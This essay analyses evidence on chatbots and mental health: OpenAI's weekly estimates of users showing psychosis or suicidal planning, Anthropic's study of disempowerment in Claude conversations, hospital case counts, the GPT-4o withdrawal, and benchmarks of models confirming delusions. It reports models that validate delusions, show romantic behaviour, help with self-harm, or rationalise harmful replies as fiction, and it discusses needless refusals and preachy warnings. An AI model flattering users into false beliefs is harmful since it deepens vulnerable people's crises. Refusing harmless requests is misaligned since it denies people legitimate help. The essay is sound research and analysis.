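OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a count across all ChatGPT users. A count like this is needed to show how common delusions or suicidal crises are among chatbot users, because nineteen chat logs and a few dozen case reports can't show it.

| Sign | Share of users in a week | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
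|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so together they include fewer than three million people. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan, while the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The number of users who expressed any suicidal thoughts was therefore probably higher than 1.2 million.

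OpenAI has grown since then, announcing more than a billion users in August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (凤凰网, 2026). That may not be a weekly figure.

### How OpenAI made the estimates

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations. The company had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of each problem, and outside clinicians had reviewed its definitions. A detection system flagged conversations that seemed to fit them. OpenAI's post does not give the sample size, a margin of error or the system's error rate.

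The figures date from after the most sycophantic versions of GPT-4o had stopped being the default in ChatGPT. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress.

The count of users includes many people who showed signs of psychosis or mania only briefly. The share of users flagged for these signs is about seven times the share of messages flagged. If the average user sent 28 messages a week (a hypothetical number), the average flagged user would have sent about four flagged messages, or between two and six allowing for rounding. Someone like Allan Brooks, who talked to ChatGPT for 14 hours a day, would be far from typical of this group.

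### Signs, diagnoses and errors

OpenAI counted signs of distress in conversations, not diagnoses, so its system might flag a novelist writing a paranoid character or a woman describing her brother's delusions. It would also miss a man in a psychotic episode who asked ChatGPT only for recipes.

As with flags for self-harm, false alarms matter more when real cases are rare. The share of users that a system flags is

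flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

where sensitivity is the proportion of real cases that it catches. Suppose OpenAI's system catches 80% of real cases. The same flagged share of 0.07% could then come from very different true shares, depending on how often the system flags someone by mistake.

| Users without signs whom the system flags | True share of users | People, at 800 million weekly users |
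|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0875% | 700,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.0625% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.025% | 200,000 |

These error rates are hypothetical, and OpenAI may have corrected its estimates for known mistakes. But it acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases.

The count also doesn't show how ChatGPT answered these people. GPT-5 gave a satisfactory reply in 91% of OpenAI's test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were difficult. The tests therefore don't show that 9% of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply.

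### Comparison with the general population

Roughly 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder in a given year. In American surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and between 1% and 2% say they made a plan. OpenAI's percentages of users are lower, but they cover a week rather than a year, so the difference is not necessarily reassuring.

To compare them, one would have to know how long people's symptoms last and how many of those people would tell ChatGPT:

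expected weekly share = yearly share × (weeks affected / 52) × chance of telling ChatGPT

If 1.5% of users plan suicide at some point in a year, the share who mention it to ChatGPT in a given week depends on how long the planning lasts and how often they bring it up. If it lasts ten weeks on average and half of them mention it in each of those weeks, the expected share is 0.14%. That is almost exactly what OpenAI found, and the calculation assumes that ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. If planning lasts two weeks and only one person in ten mentions it each week, the expected share is 0.006%, and OpenAI's figure would be alarming.

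The same applies to psychosis. If a third of people with a psychotic disorder have symptoms in a given week, and half of those with symptoms reveal them to ChatGPT, the expected share of users is 0.067%. Including people with mania would raise the figure.

Excess harm is the number of people in distress minus the number who would have been in distress without the chatbot. If the expected share for psychosis and mania without ChatGPT were 0.06%, the excess would be 0.01% of users, or 80,000 people. If it were 0.08%, ChatGPT would have reduced the number in distress by 80,000. Nobody knows the expected share nearly well enough to tell which case is true.

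A real increase in psychosis can also be too small to notice in the weekly share. About 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, which would mean 200,000 new cases a year among 800 million users. If ChatGPT raised that number by a tenth, 20,000 more people would become ill every year. Even if each of them showed signs for ten weeks, the weekly share would rise only from 0.07% to about 0.0705%.

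Multiplying the weekly count by 52 doesn't give a yearly total, because the same people may show signs in more than one week. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week.

ChatGPT's users also differ from the general population, especially in age. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a RAND survey in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. Those are the peak years for the onset of psychosis, so rates for the whole population may be too low a baseline for ChatGPT's users.

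Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range doesn't measure how many people become ill.

### Anthropic's study of Claude

Anthropic has published a count of what its chatbot did, rather than of users' symptoms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 to study what it calls disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or take actions they would not otherwise have chosen.

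A small model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as most technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment. Reality distortion counted as severe if Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or given the user fabricated information in the conversation.

By this measure, 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, had the potential for severe reality distortion. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, since OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations. If each user had ten conversations a week and the severe ones were spread at random, about 0.76% of users would have at least one in a given week. If a few people accounted for most of the severe conversations, the share would be much lower. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so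 they could not tell how the severe ones were distributed among users.

They also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as telling Claude "you've opened my eyes". They found these in 0.048% of conversations, which would be about 720 of the 1.5 million. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. The team considers the percentage a lower bound, because people can act on a false belief without telling Claude. But it may also include users whose beliefs are true, because a model that reads only the conversation can't check, for example, whether a user's colleague really is harassing her.

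The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people had not rated severe.

The rate also depends on what people use a chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential for at least moderate disempowerment of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software came up in about 40% of all the conversations, so a chatbot that people used mainly for companionship might have a much higher overall rate.

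In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, Claude usually agreed with a belief the user already held and rarely invented facts. Most of these users asked for validation and then built on it, and the distortion tended to grow during the conversation. The pattern is similar in the logs of people who reported harm from delusional spirals, but the Claude conversations came from ordinary traffic.

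The team also analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. But it was still above average when users had adopted a false belief.

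This is evidence, from a real product, of the problem OpenAI had when it trained on thumbs-up ratings. The evidence is limited because users who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid conversation. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Best-of-N sampling with this model did not make such replies much more or less common. Training a chatbot with this reward model might therefore not worsen the problem, but it would not remove it.

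The share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was gradual. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or they may have had fewer basic errors to complain about, which would make conversations like these a larger share of those rated.

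### Counts by journalists and hospitals

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project has collected 185 accounts, but some involve other chatbots. Both numbers depend on who came forward or whom reporters found, so dividing either by the number of ChatGPT users would not give a meaningful rate.

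The Times later heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she had evaluated in a year for violent felony charges. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had grown after long conversations with AI.

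Vanderbilt has since searched its records, so its cases can be compared with a total. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* looked for terms such as "ChatGPT" in notes from December 2022 to April 2026. Among patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, 73 had relevant notes. Three raters judged that 28 of these patients had AI psychosis and 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

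Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 215,712 people received mental health care at Vanderbilt, so the 28 patients make up 0.013% of them. Most of those people did not have psychosis, so the share among patients who did would be higher. As in the Danish study, the records miss anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in the Danish cases to greater awareness among staff, according to Neuroscience News.

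In 64% of the Vanderbilt cases, the raters thought AI had mainly amplified distorted ideas the patient already had. About 61% of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. People may be more susceptible early in an illness, but doctors may also question new patients more closely about what preceded it. Most cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but this is weak evidence that the model contributed, because by then more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem.

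These counts can't be added together. The psychologist's seven patients may be among Vanderbilt's 28, and people who spoke to a newspaper may also have written to the Human Line Project.

Surveys can reach people who never see a doctor. The Savvy Gamer describes one in which between 13.3% and 30.7% of users at elevated risk of psychosis agreed with each of several statements about delusion-related interactions with chatbots. Users at elevated risk were also more likely than others to seek emotional support from AI. But agreeing with a statement doesn't mean a person has a delusion, and people answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the elevated risk or the chatbot use came first.

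### Studies that could measure excess harm

A company could measure part of the excess through a staggered release. It could give a model it believes is safer to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else, then compare how many people in each group show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. The detection system would make similar mistakes in both groups, so they would be unlikely to create a difference, unless the new model changed how people wrote.

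The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares showing signs in the two groups. If the safer model's share were 0.07% and the older model's were a fifth higher, at 0.084%, each group would need about 616,000 people, which is less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users. This design would show whether one model does more harm than another, not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

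It would also still count signs of illness rather than diagnoses. To study diagnoses, researchers would need users' permission to link the dates and amount of their chatbot use to their health records. They could then compare each person's risk of a first episode soon after they began heavy use with their risk at other times. This would prevent family history and other lasting differences between people from distorting the result, but mania that had already begun could still have caused the heavy use.

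Linking health records to a staggered release would deal with that problem, because users would be assigned a model at random. But first episodes are so rare that detecting a 20% difference within three months would take about seven million people in each group. Following people for a year would reduce that to about 1.7 million per group, but would mean keeping half of all participants on the model the company thought was less safe.

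## GPT-5 and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it ChatGPT's default and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less sycophantic in OpenAI's tests, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

Within hours, people were posting petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI does not seem to have expected grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

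### The people who mourned it

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks; 6% did both. Some people had named their chatbot and believed that its identity depended on the model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

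Lai argues that the forced switch turned private grief into organised protest. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to mention friendship or betrayal. This is weak evidence about what caused the protest, because someone who already sees the switch as a matter of rights is likely to mention choice too.

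Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months and concluded that a newer model does not necessarily replace what long-term users valued in the old one. But both studies sampled people using a campaign's hashtag, so neither can show how most users felt. Reactions also varied. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and an English-speaking one who mainly complained about weaker reasoning.

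These people's distress suggests that some of them were emotionally dependent on GPT-4o, though a novelist, for example, could have been angry about losing a good writing tool without being emotionally dependent on it.

### "Code Orange" and adjustable warmth

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all OpenAI employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

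The message is good evidence that a senior manager thought OpenAI was losing users because the chatbot was safer. It doesn't show that he was right, since rivals were improving their products at the same time. A team can also pursue a target for daily use without flattery, by making answers faster or more accurate.

OpenAI was already making ChatGPT warmer again. In mid-October Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that customers could soon choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Later versions added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In principle these settings can change a chatbot's tone without making it more agreeable, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial a friendlier manner alone increased attachment. The people who choose the warmest setting may also be those most likely to become attached.

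Altman also announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations, which OpenAI had barred since its dispute over Replika. The company said it would ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect users' wellbeing. In January 2026 it was still working towards a version for adults, and in August it still used a separate filter meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. Romance could be good for business if it keeps people talking, especially on a chatbot that carries advertising.

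### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. By Wu's count, the model had been available for 641 days, 451 of them as the default.

The 0.1% figure makes the group of GPT-4o users look smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated the group at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but the New York Times had already described ChatGPT as having hundreds of millions. Most users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose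 it.

Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's service for software developers, which still offered GPT-4o. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The most recent remaining version was from November 2024, before the sycophantic updates of 2025.

Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a close friend, because they were losing the support they relied on. The protest posts can't show whether these users were better off a few months later. Zhao and colleagues' experiment on giving up AI can't show this either, because its volunteers probably included few people who were deeply attached to it.

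### The safeguards and their measured effects

OpenAI's main change was to retrain GPT-5 with help from clinicians. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors wrote model answers, rated replies or advised on what a good reply should contain. OpenAI also used its guides to sensitive conversations in the training, and released the new version in October 2025.

| Subject | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in hard test cases, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Reduction in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Estimated reduction in bad replies in real use since August |
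|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | 80% |

The largest improvements were on the hard test cases, which language models graded. On psychosis and mania, bad replies fell 89%, from 73% to 8%. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly, which explains part of the gain.

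The clinicians found a smaller improvement. In difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, they judged GPT-5's replies undesirable about 39% less often than GPT-4o's. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, while two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

The table also suggests that much of the improvement came in October. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI was using in August, when it first tried to remove GPT-4o, met the standard in barely a quarter of the hardest conversations about psychosis and mania.

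OpenAI chose and worked with these clinicians, so outside checks matter. In October 2025, Nina Vasan's team at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found the new model better at detecting mental health problems. The MIT laboratory that had worked on the trial of emotional dependence also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. But Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, published in November 2025, rated the risk of teenagers using chatbots for mental health support "unacceptable". The charity had tested several companies' products and found that they handled explicit talk of suicide better than before, but could not safely deal with the full range of mental illness.

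A second safeguard is routing, which passes a message to a different model when the system detects distress. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* explains that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, apply safety rules more consistently. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said that ChatGPT switched models one message at a time and would name the active model if asked. A person who had chosen GPT-4o and began to write about a bereavement could therefore get a reply from another model mid-conversation. The #Keep4o campaign added this to its complaints. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that by October the company was sending many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead, to give quicker answers. The company's results do not separate the effects of routing and retraining.

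In May 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. A separate model writes them, and the company keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI reports that in more than 4,000 checks they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A wrong note could lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary question as a threat. In the company's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

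ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions. OpenAI's report on its October results gives no separate figure for these reminders, so it is unclear whether people stop when they see one.

Other protections are for teenagers. Parents can receive an alert if their child seems to be planning self-harm, and by January 2026 OpenAI was estimating users' ages in most countries. When the system estimates that a user is under 18, the model should refuse romantic role-play and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models it released that August, scores the larger one 0.987 out of 1 on difficult test conversations with teenagers about self-harm, 0.921 on emotional reliance and 0.808 on eating disorders. These scores measure how the model treats users classified as teenagers, not how often the system mistakes a teenager for an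 adult or how often a parent's alert arrives in time.

### Simulated users in 2025

For *The Psychogenic Machine*, independent researchers Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) built a test from 16 conversations in which a user drifts into a delusion over 12 messages and finally asks for help with something harmful. The conversations came in pairs, with the user stating the delusion and the harmful plan openly in one version and disguising them as reasonable requests in the other.

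GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the replies. A reply scored 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for going along without confirming it and 2 for endorsing it. A similar scale measured help with the harmful request. The last score was the number of replies, out of the final six, that suggested professional or social support.

| Model | Confirming delusions (0–2) | Helping with harm (0–2) | Suggesting support (0–6) |
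|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

All eight models in the study confirmed delusions to some extent, and they did significantly worse when the user disguised the request. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested support.

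The user's messages in this test are fixed, so a good reply cannot change what the user writes next. Spiral-Bench, by the researcher Sam Paech, avoids this by having another language model, Kimi K2, play a trusting "seeker". The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes 30 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracy theories. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points, while one version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 22.4.

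Around the time GPT-5 did well on both tests, its August version met OpenAI's standard in only 27% of hard conversations about psychosis and mania. The three tests may have used different versions of the model, but the gap also shows how much a score depends on the difficulty of the cases. A score is useful for comparing models on the same test but is weak evidence of how safe a chatbot is in general.

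### Real conversations replayed to newer models

The models in those tests are now old. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba on excerpts of up to 20 messages from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. For each user message in an excerpt, they gave each model the excerpt's original text up to that message, asked it for the next reply and had GPT-5.1 check the reply for one of 16 behaviours.

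The table shows how often the behaviour under test appeared, grouped into three categories.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion | Relational behaviour, such as romantic interest | Helping with self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chats | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
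| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

The original chats are a misleading baseline because the team selected excerpts for their bad replies. Almost any new attempt would look better, including one by the same model. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the retested GPT-4o is fairer, and the improvement is still large.

Newer models were not always safer. GPT-4o behaved delusionally more often than its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo, which did so 32.3% of the time. Anthropic's large Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's newer or larger Gemini models were not reliably better than the others. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusional behaviour, at 12.8%, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A model can achieve a low rate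 of delusional behaviour by not engaging, but that does little to help someone in danger.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Moore and colleagues took their scoring thresholds from their earlier study of the chat logs, in which Gemini labelled the messages. GPT-5.1 may make different mistakes from Gemini, and it may also judge replies from other OpenAI models more leniently.

OpenAI has since released several newer models, which it tests in deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users that adapt to each reply. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the company's rules in 98.1% of its replies about mental health, 96.1% of those about emotional reliance and 90.1% of those about self-harm. Its self-harm score was significantly worse than that of the model it replaced in ChatGPT, which scored 96.7%. At these rates, 20 replies about self-harm in such a test would include an average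 of two that broke the rules, compared with fewer than one for the older model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the next model performed at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all the company's safety evaluations. The new model did better in all six categories of the tests for teenagers, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

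### Whether the tests predict real conversations

Researchers usually test a model through the developer API, not the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, using 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in ChatGPT and half through the API. Two people graded each conversation, and the results in ChatGPT differed considerably from those through the API. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, which supports the main finding of the automated tests. But the API results also shifted when the team repeated the test two months later, although the models had the same names.

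Each test leaves out part of a real spiral. A scripted user's messages don't change in response to the model's replies, and a language model playing a user may give in more or less easily than a person would. The replayed chats contain real people's words, but a model that would have calmed the person at the third message still has to answer the tenth as though it had not. It also has to continue from another model's many mistakes, in a conversation it might never have reached by itself.

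OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with both simulated and real users. The model did worse on self-harm with simulated users, but the company saw no increase in undesirable replies with real ones. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference. The simulations may have exaggerated the problem, or the trial with real users may have been too small to detect an increase.

This decision resembles the one OpenAI made in April 2025, when it also gave results from real users more weight than a warning. In 2025 it relied on users' approval and return visits, but in 2026 it counted undesirable replies.

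### Long conversations

Long conversations were still a weakness after GPT-5's release. Vasan said in 2025 that the model could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

DelusionEval tested this directly by adding more of the earlier conversation to each excerpt. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm without the added messages, and 41.1% failed with 350 of them. Only some of the chats had that much earlier material, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same cases.

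Moore and colleagues found that chat length had an effect even after they adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown a given behaviour. The adjustment matters because a longer history might do harm simply by giving the model more bad replies to imitate. Each 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relational behaviour by about six, and reduced attempts to discourage harm by about four. These changes are small in a chat of ordinary length, but they could add up in one as long as Allan Brooks's.

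Reasoning before answering made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's overall results. The team also read a larger Qwen model's reasoning and found that it often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction. In one case, the model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient as a scientific matter but was "alive" within the story.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved significantly in conversations where no single message reveals the danger. If outside tests confirm this, the weakness has shrunk since GPT-5.4.

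### Coldness and excessive caution

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. The study ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated grader scored all three models between 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10 for empathy. Scores for recognizing crises rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

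This doesn't show that users imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to be warm, which may have hidden a difference in the models' usual manner, and many of the protesters would not have been using GPT-5-mini, a small model. They also graded the replies with their own company's tool. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o showed relational behaviour about three times as often as GPT-5.4. People who missed a friend or partner may have noticed that difference, even if the new model acknowledged their feelings just as well.

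There is better evidence of excessive caution. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it admitted that ChatGPT still gave unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". It later reported that GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer judgemental warnings than earlier models, while handling harmful requests more safely. If that is right, a company can reduce needless caution and unsafe responses at the same time, at least when it starts with a model that often produces both.

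Needless referrals are harder to count because clinicians disagree about when a chatbot should offer advice itself. Vasan praised GPT-5 for giving specific recommendations for a person's symptoms instead of just suggesting a crisis line. Keeman and Keeman's grader marked GPT-5-mini down for giving advice that it rated as better left to a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, the model scored 7.64 for safe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of rule-breaking don't settle the disagreement. The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that they measure whether a reply violates the company's policy, when what matters is whether it helps or harms the recipient.
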